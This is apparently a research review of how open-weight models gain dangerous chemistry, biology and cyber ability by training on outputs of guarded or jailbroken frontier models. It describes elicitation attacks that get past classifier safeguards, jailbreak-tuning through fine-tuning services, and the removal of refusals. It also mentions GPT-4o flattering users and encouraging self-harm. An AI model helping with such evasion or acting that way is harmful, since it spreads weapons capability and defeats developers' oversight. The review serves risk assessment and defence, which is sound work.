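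In the formal version, an attacker sends a series of prompts to a set of models, choosing each prompt based on the earlier answers. A function $r(o)$ equals 1 if output $o$ is the harmful product the attacker wants, and 0 otherwise. The attacker succeeds if any output has $r(o) = 1$. If only the weak model produces such an output, then every output of the frontier model was harmless, but the attack may still have been impossible without the frontier model.

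Jones and colleagues tested this on 300 tasks that each called for a working program with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's strongest model, refused and scored 0%. Llama 2 70B was willing but scored only 2%, or 3% when it did the work in two steps. When Claude wrote a clean program and Llama then added the flaw, the pair succeeded 43% of the time. Splitting the task barely helped Llama when it worked alone, so Claude's skill must explain most of the difference.

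GPT-4 judged these programs because paying security professionals to check 12,000 outputs would have cost too much. Some pairings gained little. Mixtral, another open-weight model, scored 25% alone and between 24% and 31% with help. The paper predicts that the risk will grow as frontier models improve, but its programming results support this only weakly. Replacing the smallest Claude 3 model with the largest raised Llama 2 70B's score from 39% to 43%, a difference that could be due to chance.

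### Combining the models during training

An attacker who works this way needs the frontier model for every new task, so its developer can still change the model or close the account. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, removed that dependence by combining the models during training. They call the method an elicitation attack. It begins with an open-weight model that is willing but weak and a closed model that is strong but guarded, and it has three stages:

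1. The attacker writes questions in a field next to the harmful task, none of which asks for dangerous information.
2. The guarded model answers them.
3. The attacker fine-tunes the open-weight model on the questions and answers.

The teacher has no reason to refuse, so the attacker doesn't need a jailbreak (an input that gets a model to answer a request it was trained to refuse). After the third stage, the student runs on the attacker's hardware, and the teacher's developer cannot control what it does.

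For the harmful target, the team used eight chemical-weapons tasks from earlier research on classifiers. Most of its training sets held about 5,000 questions with answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The main set had 9.7 million tokens, which would cost about $194 at the current price of Claude Opus 5.5. The team screened out material with an evident weapons use, which an actual attacker wouldn't bother to do, so that any improvement would have to come from harmless answers.

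The students were versions of Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 8B that no longer refused anything. Removing refusals can damage a model, so fine-tuning might only repair that damage. The team checked this on harmless chemistry problems. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.87 with its refusals and 0.81 without them, and the student scored 1.41 after fine-tuning, so repair can explain only a small part of the gain.

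### Measuring the gain

The main figure is again the performance gap recovered, or PGR. If $m$ is a model's score on a task, then

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{m(\text{trained student}) - m(\text{untrained student})}{m(\text{reference}) - m(\text{untrained student})}$$

Suppose a student scores 30 before training and 50 after, while a stronger reference model scores 80. Training closed 20 points of the 50-point gap, so the PGR is 40%. The PGR is negative if training made the student worse, and above 100% if the student overtook the reference. Here the reference was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, jailbroken so that it would attempt the tasks. The team averaged the PGR across tasks with equal weight, excluding any on which the reference wasn't clearly better than the untrained student.

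The results depend on how answers are scored, and Kaunismaa and colleagues used two methods. The first is a rubric that counts how many expected technical keywords appear in an answer. They distrusted the rubric, so they designed a second method, the anchored comparison. A judge model compares the answer with fixed anchor answers from strong models, one subgoal at a time, and gives a score from 0 to 8, where 4 means equal to the anchors. The anchors don't have to be correct, because they serve only as a constant standard.

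To check both measures, chemical weapons experts chose the answer more useful to a novice in each of 120 pairs. The anchored comparison agreed with their choice 88% of the time. The rubric agreed 75% of the time, barely better than the 72% achieved by always choosing the longer answer. It was worse than a word count at predicting how strongly the experts preferred one answer. In another check, the rubric rated procedures from an expert-vetted chemistry journal about the same as Llama's attempts and far below Claude's, while the anchored comparison ranked the journal first.

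So the anchored comparison is much more trustworthy than the rubric, although the experts saw only four of the eight tasks. The figures below come from the anchored comparison unless labeled as rubric scores.

### What the students learned

Llama 3.3 70B gave the largest gain of the four students, and the team used it for most of the follow-up work.

| What Llama 3.3 70B trained on | Gap recovered |
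|---|---|
| Chemistry textbooks | −4.6% |
| Textbooks recast as questions and answers | −1.7% |
| Harmless answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 38.8% |
| Harmless answers from Claude 4 Opus | 71.1% |

The smallest student, Llama 3.1 8B, recovered 24.7%. Gains were larger on rubric scores, up to 61.5%, but they add little evidence because of how that measure works.

The textbook rows show that training on textbooks achieved nothing, even though the textbook set was larger than Claude's. This matters because an obvious objection is that anyone can read about chemistry without a frontier model. Training each student on questions and answers it had written itself made some students worse and helped others only slightly. Both substitutes lacked something that was in the teacher's answers. The textbooks only covered high school to undergraduate level, though, so a determined person might still be able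 to assemble a better set from advanced public sources.

Llama was trained on harmless answers to questions about the same set of compounds, and its score rose more with each newer, stronger teacher from Anthropic's and OpenAI's model families. In the coding-agent experiments, by contrast, the strongest teacher produced the weakest student. The reason may be that a chemistry answer contains the whole procedure for the student to imitate, while an agent's best reasoning is often hidden.

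The number of examples an attacker needs is less certain. In their conference slides, Kaunismaa and colleagues put it at about 1,000 for a significant gain. On some tasks the student stopped improving after 500 examples, and on others it was still improving at 10,000. But this was the only experiment in which the team didn't control answer length, and longer answers get higher scores. For one task, they estimated that doubling the length without improving the content could look like recovering 44% of the gap. They held answers to around 6,200 characters in the other experiments, so the evidence for the gain from 5,000 examples is stronger than the evidence for the 1,000 figure.

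The team also measured how much protection the teacher's refusals had provided. They jailbroke Claude 3.5 Sonnet to produce a training set about chemical weapons, leaving out the agents in the test tasks, and compared it with a harmless set made by the same process. The harmful set recovered 50.9% of the gap and the harmless set 33.7%, so refusals prevented about a third of the gain that harmful data would have given. Harmless answers from Claude 4 Opus improved the student more than harmful answers from the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, so using a newer teacher more than offset the effect of refusals.

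### Is it only style?

In the Berkeley experiments, crowd workers mistook a ChatGPT-like tone for knowledge. A judge model might make the same mistake about a student that has learned to write long, confident, numbered procedures.

To test whether style explained the gain, the team had the same teacher write similar-looking answers in six fields, at varying distances from the target. If style were the cause, the fields should have worked about equally well. The closest field recovered 33.7% of the gap, its nearest neighbour 28.6%, and the least useful one 7.4%. All six sets were in Claude's style, so style alone probably accounts for no more than about 7 points, or roughly a fifth of the largest gain. It could account for more if training on the wrong field also hurt performance. Some of the gain from the distant fields may reflect skill rather than style, since the eight tasks include safety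 and measurement work common to many sciences.

Showing the untrained model some of Claude's answers as examples in the prompt recovered up to 17.5% of the gap. Going from 20 examples to 50 didn't help. The comparison with training is rough, because this test had looser length control, but it suggests that a fair part of the gain from training comes from drawing out what the student already knew, much as Muennighoff and colleagues thought about mathematics.

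The student seems to have improved at chemistry in general without learning much that was specific to weapons. On four tasks, the team checked how often its answers contained a correct overall route to the product. The rate rose from 0% to 11% on one task, fell from 23% to 0% on another, and hardly changed on the other two. Kaunismaa and colleagues call the rise concerning because harmless data seems to have taught the model something harmful that it didn't know. But there were only 40 answers per task, so 11% is four or five answers, and the fall was larger. The gains were also generally smallest on the tasks that depended most on harmful facts.

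### What better answers are worth in a laboratory

The scores in this experiment measure the quality of written instructions, as judged by a model that agrees fairly well with experts about which of two answers is better. Nobody used the instructions to make anything, so the scores don't measure uplift in the full sense, which is how much better a person does at a task with a model than without it.

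The judge misses many errors. When the team planted realistic mistakes in good answers, the anchored comparison caught and marked down about half of them, while the rubric caught about a tenth. In chemistry a single wrong step can ruin a procedure, so an answer can score well and still be useless.

Success also doesn't rise in proportion to text quality. As an invented example, suppose a procedure has 20 steps that must all be right, and errors are independent. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time writes a fully correct procedure about 1% of the time. At 90% per step, it succeeds 12% of the time, and at 97%, 54%. The 7-point gain from 90% to 97% raises the success rate far more than the 10-point gain from 80% to 90%. Recovering 40% of a gap could therefore mean almost nothing in practice, or a great deal, depending on where the student started and how good the reference was.

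Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the reference model, scored well below the published text on the harmless journal procedures (2.6 against 4.6), while Llama scored 0.8. Claude may do better on the weapons tasks, which were probably easier. But a student that has closed 40% of the gap to Claude may still be far from giving reliable instructions.

A skilled chemist would notice and correct some of the errors, but would also need the model less. Materials, equipment and practical technique are further obstacles that a written answer doesn't remove.

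Other ways of testing models have similar limits. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's report on its own model, assesses chemical risk with a multiple-choice test and acknowledges that this measures knowledge rather than the ability to develop or deploy a weapon. The anchored comparison at least grades full procedures. In biology, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) notes that most earlier benchmark studies tested a model's knowledge with a single query, and that studies of human uplift typically assess one model at a time. To show how much an elicitation attack helps novices, an uplift study would have to compare how they perform with the student model before and after its training.

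### A reference from 2024

A PGR depends on the reference model as much as on the student. In the invented example above, a reference that scored 90 instead of 80 would lower the same student's PGR from 40% to 33%, though the student would be just as dangerous. With Claude 4 Opus as teacher, Llama recovered 71.1% of the gap to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out in 2024. Frontier models have improved a lot since then, and Llama's share of the gap to Claude 4 Opus itself would presumably be smaller.

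The 40% figure describes one pair of models, both now old, so quoting it today as the share of frontier ability that passes through harmless answers would be a mistake.

Open-weight models have improved too. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that in August 2025 OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's closed frontier model on a test of practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting. When the gap is that small, a closed teacher can teach an open-weight model little, at least on what the test measures. Elicitation attacks are most dangerous when a closed model is well ahead of open-weight models in a dangerous field and its developer relies on safeguards to keep users from getting the extra capability.

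For safety, a student's absolute level of capability matters more than the percentage of the gap it recovers. Kaunismaa and colleagues acknowledge that their students don't match frontier models. But they worry that if a frontier model far exceeds the level at which capability becomes dangerous, a student could recover only part of the gap and still cross that level. Their experiment shows that the same open-weight model became more capable at harmful tasks whenever somebody released a better teacher, though it doesn't show where the dangerous level lies.

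### Biology, cyberattacks and the missing replications

No independent team appears to have published a replication or rebuttal of the chemistry result. The evidence therefore comes from one group, several of whose members work at Anthropic. The company has a commercial interest in warning people about distillation, but the paper also exposes a weakness in the company's own safeguards, which makes that a less likely motive. The controls are good, but the result should still be tested with another group's judge, on newer models and in a different subject.

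Kaunismaa and colleagues ask whether the method works in fields that depend more on knowledge, such as biology. One of their eight tasks turned out to concern mainly a biological agent, and harmless data from the matching field helped a surprising amount, which is weak evidence that it might. Facts pass to a student less easily than working habits do, so if a biological task depends on a few specialised facts that the teacher withholds, harmless answers shouldn't help much. If it depends mostly on general laboratory competence, they might help about as much as they did in chemistry.

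For cyberattacks, the closest evidence is the programming experiment by Jones and colleagues, but it combined models at the time of use and did not train any. There is reason to expect transfer, because finding a flaw to repair it takes much the same skill as finding it to exploit it, and Raoof and colleagues nearly doubled a student's success at fixing software bugs by training it on another model's ordinary work. Researchers could test whether such a student also gets better at attacks, and more cleanly than in the chemistry case, because they can safely run an attack against a test system and see whether it works.

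### Why a filter on single answers can't see the risk

A classifier that guards a model estimates how dangerous a question $x$ and its answer $y$ are together, and blocks the answer if the estimate $d(x, y)$ is above a threshold. A jailbreak gets through when the answer is dangerous but the classifier's estimate is too low. Better training can reduce these errors.

Even a perfect classifier would pass every answer in an elicitation attack, because each one is harmless. The harm depends on things that $x$ and $y$ don't contain: how thousands of answers together change another model's parameters, how capable that model already was, and what its owner later asks it.

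Kaunismaa and colleagues tried their method against an Anthropic prototype whose classifiers had withstood thousands of hours of attempted jailbreaks. The prototype refused 99.92% of their original questions and even refused elementary questions about safe chemistry. But the team then wrote a different set of harmless questions and collected 4,035 usable answers. A student trained on those answers recovered 49.0% of the gap, compared with 47.2% for a student trained on answers from the same generation of Claude without the classifiers, so the classifiers gave no measurable protection against this attack.

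Lowering the threshold further would mean refusing more legitimate science. But in the results by field, only data close to the target helped much, so a developer could in principle restrict just a narrow area to vetted customers. A developer could also examine all of an account's questions together, but a company building a chemistry assistant for its own laboratories might send much the same questions as an attacker.

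Judging answers by their apparent subject may also miss some of what a student model learns from them. *Beyond Owls* (2026) studies subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a teacher's traits from data that seems unrelated to them. It reports that some simple abilities, such as counting letters more accurately, can pass this way, though the effect is sensitive to the exact setup. Nobody has shown this kind of transfer for an ability as complicated as weapons chemistry.

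Safety testing misses the same risk that the filters do. Kaunismaa and colleagues reviewed the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and found that they focused on attacks against the developer's own model or theft of its weights. None explicitly covered the use of harmless answers to train another developer's model. The developer of an open-weight model could test it before release by fine-tuning it on answers from the best teacher available. But the test would be out of date once the next frontier model was released, and by then anyone could have downloaded the weights.

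## What changes when the teacher has been jailbroken or fine-tuned to drop its safeguards?

A teacher without working safeguards answers dangerous questions, so a student can train on material that refusals normally keep out. This made less difference than one might expect in the chemistry experiment, where harmless answers alone produced two-thirds of the gain that harmful ones did. The bigger change is that a lapse continues to matter after the developer of a closed model fixes it, because anyone who saved the model's answers can still train on them.

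### Why a repair doesn't recall the answers

The argument has four steps:

1. Someone gets a strong model to answer without restraint, for a time.
2. They save its answers.
3. They train a student on what they saved.
4. The developer repairs the teacher, and the student keeps what it learned.

Researchers have jailbroken closed models many times, including models guarded by classifiers. Kaunismaa and colleagues trained a student on harmful answers from a jailbroken Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the student improved. Customers can save such answers as ordinary text files on their own computers. Nobody appears to have tested a student before and after its teacher was repaired, but it is safe to infer that the repair wouldn't change the student, because the student runs on separate hardware and doesn't consult the teacher.

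The saved answers may also be useful for training later models. In the chemistry experiment, Claude's harmless answers improved four different open-weight models, so a stored set can work on more than one. When a better open-weight model comes out, whoever has the answers could use them to train it. Nobody knows how much that would help, and a stronger model has less to learn from an older teacher's answers.

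The number of answers that got out matters to the developer, as well as the time it took to fix the vulnerability. Most of the chemistry training sets held about 5,000 answers. At an assumed pace of one answer every ten seconds, a customer would collect that many in about 14 hours.

Someone with a single project in mind may not need a student, because they can question the teacher while the jailbreak works and keep the answers. A student becomes useful when they think of more questions after the jailbreak has stopped working. The teacher's developer also has no record of what the student answers.

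### Three sources of unguarded answers

A jailbreak changes only a model's input. Fine-tuning changes its parameters, so the effects persist across conversations, as *Unified Defense for Large Language Models against Jailbreak and Fine-Tuning Attacks* (2025) explains. Fine-tuning doesn't always require having the weights. Some developers of closed models sell a service that trains a private copy on examples the customer uploads and keeps that copy on the developer's servers.

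Unguarded answers can come from a closed model that someone has jailbroken or altered through a fine-tuning service, or from an open-weight model altered on their own computer. The developer keeps a different amount of control in each of these three cases.

| | Closed, jailbroken | Closed, altered through a fine-tuning service | Open-weight, altered at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | The developer can update filters or retrain the model | The developer can screen the examples, test the altered copy and filter its answers | Nobody can patch copies that others hold |
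| Watch | Every conversation passes through the developer's servers | So do the training examples | There is no central record |
| Withdraw | The developer can close the account or the whole service | The developer can delete the altered copy | Nobody can recall the weights |
| Recall saved answers | No | No | No |

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI models, one closed and one open-weight. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the previous version. It cannot do the same with the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

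A developer that controls a fine-tuning service can delete a copy of its model that has been altered to drop its safeguards, but only if it notices the abuse. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, argue that a provider can detect this kind of attack and revoke the altered model. But Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak-Tuning*, report that they got past the moderation of such services. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic then complied fully with harmful requests and gave detailed, high-quality answers.

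Distillation adds the least when the teacher is an open-weight model, even though that case looks worst in the table. Whoever has altered an open-weight model already has a permanent copy without safeguards, and would distil it mainly to get a model that is smaller and cheaper to run. Distillation matters more when the teacher is closed and well ahead of the open-weight models, because it can turn temporary access into a lasting, though partial, copy of an ability that nobody could otherwise download.

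### What it costs to remove refusals

By 2023, removing a model's refusals already took little money or data. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples, and the model then gave high-quality answers to harmful requests. Toh and Jain list other results from that period. Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B with less than $200 of computing, Yang and colleagues needed about 100 examples to undo safety training, and Zhan and colleagues removed a closed model's protections through its fine-tuning service.

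These figures are now mostly of historical interest, because someone who wants an open-weight model without refusals seldom has to make one. According to Casper and colleagues, people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. Even Kaunismaa and colleagues downloaded ready-made versions of their student models. A user who can find a suitable model only has to pay for the hardware to run it.

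The price is low partly because the training doesn't have to teach the model anything about the dangerous subject. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) fine-tuned three small models on 300 harmful examples each, then examined them with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. The probes separated harmful requests from harmless ones about as well after the fine-tuning as before, scoring above 0.97 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation 1. The models still carried the information that a request was harmful, but it no longer reliably led to a refusal.

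Developers are working on training that resists this kind of tampering, though Casper and colleagues expect that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards.

### Adding ability is much harder

Removing a model's refusals exposes only the ability it already has. To find out how much more a determined attacker could add, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make gpt-oss-120b dangerous before its release, as they describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They call this malicious fine-tuning, which means fine-tuning a model to remove its refusals or increase its harmful ability.

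The OpenAI team imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training infrastructure and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe prompts. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its general ability on tests such as GPQA. Then they used reinforcement learning to improve it at biology and cyberattacks. For biology they gave it a web browser and specialist data, and for cyberattacks a computer terminal and 264 puzzles from hacking competitions.

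The main comparison was with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged to be below the "High" level in its safety framework. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

The biology results show that a model may be able to answer questions it refuses. On one set of long written questions, the released model scored about 0% because it refused to answer. After malicious fine-tuning, it beat the estimated expert score of 20%. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the end of refusals and to the browser. The fine-tuned model stayed below the experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, where it had the most to learn, even though the team had built training data for that skill. It scored one point above o3 on one of the four main biology tests and below it on the other three. On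 four outside tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average.

In cybersecurity, the training made almost no difference. The score on professional-level puzzles rose by less than the margin of error, and no version of the model beat o3. On simulated computer networks, where a model has to chain many steps together, every model scored 0% unless it received hints. Removing refusals couldn't help, because the original model had never refused these tasks. Most failures came from general weaknesses as an agent, such as managing time badly, mishandling tools or giving up too early. Repeated attempts would help, but the team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker privately searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but doing so on somebody else's live system would probably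 attract attention.

The team also compared the fine-tuned model with three open-weight rivals on the main biology tests.

| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b against other open-weight models |
|---|---|
| Practical know-how, multiple choice | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Errors in laboratory protocols | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long written answers | Within the margin of error of R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking |
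| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Significantly better than all three |

The rival models had received no malicious fine-tuning, so the table understates what an attacker could get from them. It probably also overstates how much gpt-oss added to the danger. OpenAI found that at least one existing open model came close to the fine-tuned gpt-oss on most biology tests. Its Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High capability in either field, and the company then released the weights.

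An outsider can't fully check that conclusion. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI says it adopted nine. METR considers five of its six most urgent requests met. The unmet one was for clear criteria for High. OpenAI told METR that it has internal thresholds for biology but didn't share them. The criteria matter because o3 wasn't far below High. According to METR, it had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology evaluations.

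Comparing each release with the models already available can also miss a gradual rise in capability. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of small increases could reach High without any single model standing out. They also expected that even small open-weight models might reach that level if progress continued. Their "below o3" result is from August 2025, so it is weak evidence about the best open-weight models of late 2026.

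METR also notes that the study left out better-funded organisations, such as a biology company that retrains the model extensively for its own work and then publishes the weights. The company might mean no harm, but it would have done the expensive retraining for any later attacker.

### Does an unguarded teacher give worse answers?

If breaking a model's safeguards also damages its answers, a student will learn from worse examples. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured the damage. Dangerous answers are hard to mark, so the team made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, mostly in mathematics and biology, and then jailbroke them. They counted only the questions that the jailbroken model attempted:

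$$\text{jailbreak tax} = \frac{\text{normal accuracy} - \text{jailbroken accuracy}}{\text{normal accuracy}}$$

The "jailbreak tax" is the share of its accuracy that a model loses when jailbroken, so a drop from 80% to 60% is a tax of 25%. Among eight kinds of jailbreak tested, the worst reduced the model's accuracy in mathematics by up to 92% and the best reduced it by almost nothing, even when both were equally good at getting past refusals.

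Jailbreaks seem to reduce a model's capabilities less as models improve. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic tested 28 jailbreaks on five science benchmarks, mostly in biology. The small model Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning setting, lost 7.7%. Attackers can also use a better-than-average jailbreak. The strongest one in the study lowered Opus 4.6's accuracy by only 2% at that setting, and it got 92% to 100% of a set of harmful biology questions past the classifiers guarding three Claude models. The researchers recommend that developers stop relying on jailbreaks to make a model less capable.

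All of these tests used one company's models and harmless multiple-choice questions. Writing a long procedure is harder, and jailbreaks may reduce performance more when the model works as an agent. In a preliminary trial on one agent task, a selection of jailbreaks lowered Opus 4.6's performance by an average of 40%. Someone copying a jailbroken model may therefore get much worse training material from recordings of long autonomous work than from written answers.

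Neither study trained a student, so the effect on what a student learns is an inference. Jailbreaks damaged reasoning more than recall. Across Zhu and colleagues' models, accuracy fell by 21.8% on the benchmark that needs the most reasoning and by 12.0% on the one that needs the least. This pattern is unfortunate for defenders because flawed reasoning can still be useful for training, as the *s1* experiment showed. Facts have to be right, and jailbreaks disturb those less.

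The tax may also have affected the chemistry results, because the reference model there was jailbroken. If the jailbreak lowered that model's score, the students were further from its full ability than the percentages show.

Fine-tuning a model to stop refusing can also make it less capable, but it doesn't have to. Qi and colleagues found that their fine-tuned models were not always less capable than the originals. *Token Buncher* (2025) reports that one kind of harmful fine-tuning forces an attacker to choose between obedience and ability, while another largely preserves both. OpenAI's team needed only mild adjustment to preserve gpt-oss-120b's general ability. Murphy and colleagues go furthest, arguing that releasing any model that others can fine-tune also releases its "evil twin", which has the same abilities but doesn't refuse.

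### What students of unguarded teachers have learned

Few experiments have trained a student on the output of an unguarded or altered teacher. The chemistry comparison comes closest, but it probably understates what harmful answers add, because its set of harmful answers left out the chemicals in the test tasks. An attacker would ask about the intended target first. Direct answers should help most where a task depends on a few specific facts that a guarded teacher would refuse to give. This is still a prediction, because the experiment covered only one teacher, one student and one field.

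In a less familiar experiment from OpenAI's study, however, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b on an early o3 version's successful attempts at hacking puzzles, and the student didn't improve. Refusals were hardly an obstacle, since the released o3 refused only 0.7% of the team's cybersecurity tasks. Having gpt-oss rephrase the examples, to bring them closer to its usual output, made no difference.

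This result shows that training on a stronger model's attack transcripts doesn't always make the student a better attacker. But the examples came from high-school and uncategorised puzzles, and the student had already been trained extensively as an agent. Raoof and colleagues used 100,000 recorded runs and a student with much more to learn, and they got large gains in ordinary programming. A weaker student or a much larger collection of harder attacks might give a different result.

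In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) altered a teacher's attitude to harm and left its refusals alone. They made two versions of the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, one more willing to accept a risk to people for an operational goal and one less willing. Both versions answered harmless science and knowledge questions, and Tang and Yen trained separate students on each version's correct answers.

The students then faced invented workplace decisions in which reaching a goal put people at risk. Qwen2.5-7B avoided the harm in 31% of cases after learning from the harm-accepting teacher and in 59% after learning from the harm-avoiding one. For Granite-4.1-8B, the corresponding figures were 28% and 51.5%. The effect was weaker and less consistent with a second family of teachers, built on a Mistral model.

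Altering the teacher made little difference to how well the student learned science. On questions held out of training, Qwen2.5-7B scored 58% after learning from the harm-accepting teacher and 56% after learning from the other teacher. The students also showed no consistent change in how often they complied with openly harmful requests. The harmless answers passed on some of the teacher's attitude to risk, but the experiment didn't measure whether they passed on any dangerous skill.

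## Do a teacher's refusals and other traits carry over to the copy?

Tang and Yen's student models picked up some of their teacher's attitude to risk, so a cautious teacher might pass on its caution too. Developers of closed models expect the opposite. Anthropic argues that models built by unauthorised distillation are "unlikely to retain" their teacher's safeguards, so dangerous abilities can spread without many of the protections that surrounded them.

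Safeguards that sit outside the teacher model don't carry over, because a student can't learn them. Refusals often don't carry over either, mostly because copiers have little reason to collect examples of them. Tests of Chinese models have found weak safeguards, but those tests can't show that distillation is the cause.

### Safeguards that stay on the developer's servers

Customers use a closed model through its developer's service. The developer checks who holds the account, may run classifiers that read each question and answer, and monitors accounts for suspicious patterns. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, distinguishes between system-level and model-level safeguards. System-level safeguards, such as classifiers, surround the model, while model-level safeguards are part of its trained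 behaviour.

Distillation passes on only what appears in the teacher's answers. If a classifier blocks an answer, whoever is copying the model gets nothing worth training on and moves to the next question. The student therefore never sees examples of the classifier blocking answers, and training on them wouldn't give it a classifier of its own.

The copier can build classifiers for its own service, but if the model's weights are public, anyone can download them and run the model without the classifiers. This is true of any model with public weights, whether or not it was distilled. If Anthropic published Claude's weights, for example, people could run Claude without Anthropic's account checks and monitoring.

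### Refusals as training examples

A student model can learn refusals like any other text. If the training set pairs dangerous requests with refusals, fine-tuning makes the student more likely to refuse similar requests.

Copiers will seldom have many examples of refusals, because they mostly want answers about programming, reasoning and tool use, which the teacher rarely refuses to give. They also tend to throw out failed attempts, and a refusal to solve a problem looks like a failure. A copier can therefore end up with almost no refusals in its data without deciding to remove them.

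The copy's refusals also depend on the student's earlier training. A student that has only been pre-trained has had no training in refusal, while one that has been through safety training already refuses some requests, and those refusals may or may not survive fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on even ordinary, harmless data weakened refusals, though less than fine-tuning on harmful data did.

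*The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou et al., 2025) found that distilling DeepSeek's R1 into a safety-trained model made that model less safe. But R1 was a poor example of caution, so this result is weak evidence about how a model trained on Claude's outputs would behave. A better experiment would train copies of the same starting model on reasoning from a cautious teacher and from a careless one, each with and without refusals.

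### What government tests of Chinese models found

CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models in September 2025. It has since tested models from Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi, and Z.ai, which makes GLM. It ran the Kimi K3 tests jointly with the UK's AI Security Institute.

| Model and date published | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528, September 2025 | Overtly malicious requests, with a common jailbreak | Answered 94%, against 8% for US reference models |
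| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | 30 overtly malicious cyber requests, with and without public jailbreaks | Refused most |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | 10 tasks in developing software exploits | Refused none |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Sensitive biology questions | Answered far more than US models did, but fewer than other Chinese models did |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Exploit development and simulated network attacks | Safeguards prevented neither |

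R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models. The US models in that evaluation were GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports similar results for requests such as phishing and malware. DeepSeek's models complied with 95% to 100% of these requests, and the US models with 5% to 12%. These rates were measured under a jailbreak, so they don't show how often DeepSeek's models refuse a plain request.

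GLM-5.2 did much better at resisting jailbreaks, which often made its answers less detailed. Its weakness was that it would work on an exploit if the request didn't sound malicious, though it refused most cyber requests that stated a malicious purpose. A lot of legitimate security work involves similar exploit requests, so a developer has to decide which ones the model should refuse.

The comparison with American models helps show which model is easier to misuse, but it is the wrong one for judging whether refusals survive distillation. CAISI tested the safeguards of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their system-level protections on, as the public gets them, and tested GLM-5.2 with nothing added, as a person hosting it would run it. Some of the American models' advantage may therefore come from classifiers that no student model could have inherited.

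There is no comparison of safeguards for Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested the closed American models with their system-level safeguards off to measure their full ability. An earlier evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, from December 2025, covered capability and political censorship but did not report how often the model complied with harmful requests.

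All of these results come from prompting alone. CAISI (2026) points out that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards no matter how well it resists jailbreaks, so jailbreak resistance mainly protects against users who don't do this.

### Weak safeguards can be the student developer's choice

CAISI tested finished models, which reflect everything their developers did after any distillation. A developer could have added thousands of its own refusal examples or none.

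Political censorship shows how much a developer's own training can shape a model. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the US models did. CAISI later found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. If these models learned from American models, they probably didn't pick up the censorship from them. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek had Claude write censorship-safe versions of politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to avoid those topics. A company that can train a model to avoid questions about dissidents can also train it to refuse requests for malware.

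Z.ai is a useful case because it wasn't among the three companies that Anthropic accused in February 2026 of copying Claude. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls. Even so, GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks in tests by the security firm Irregular, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. None of these techniques worked against safeguarded Claude models. Their analysis comes from Anthropic, a competitor, but Irregular's result is consistent with it.

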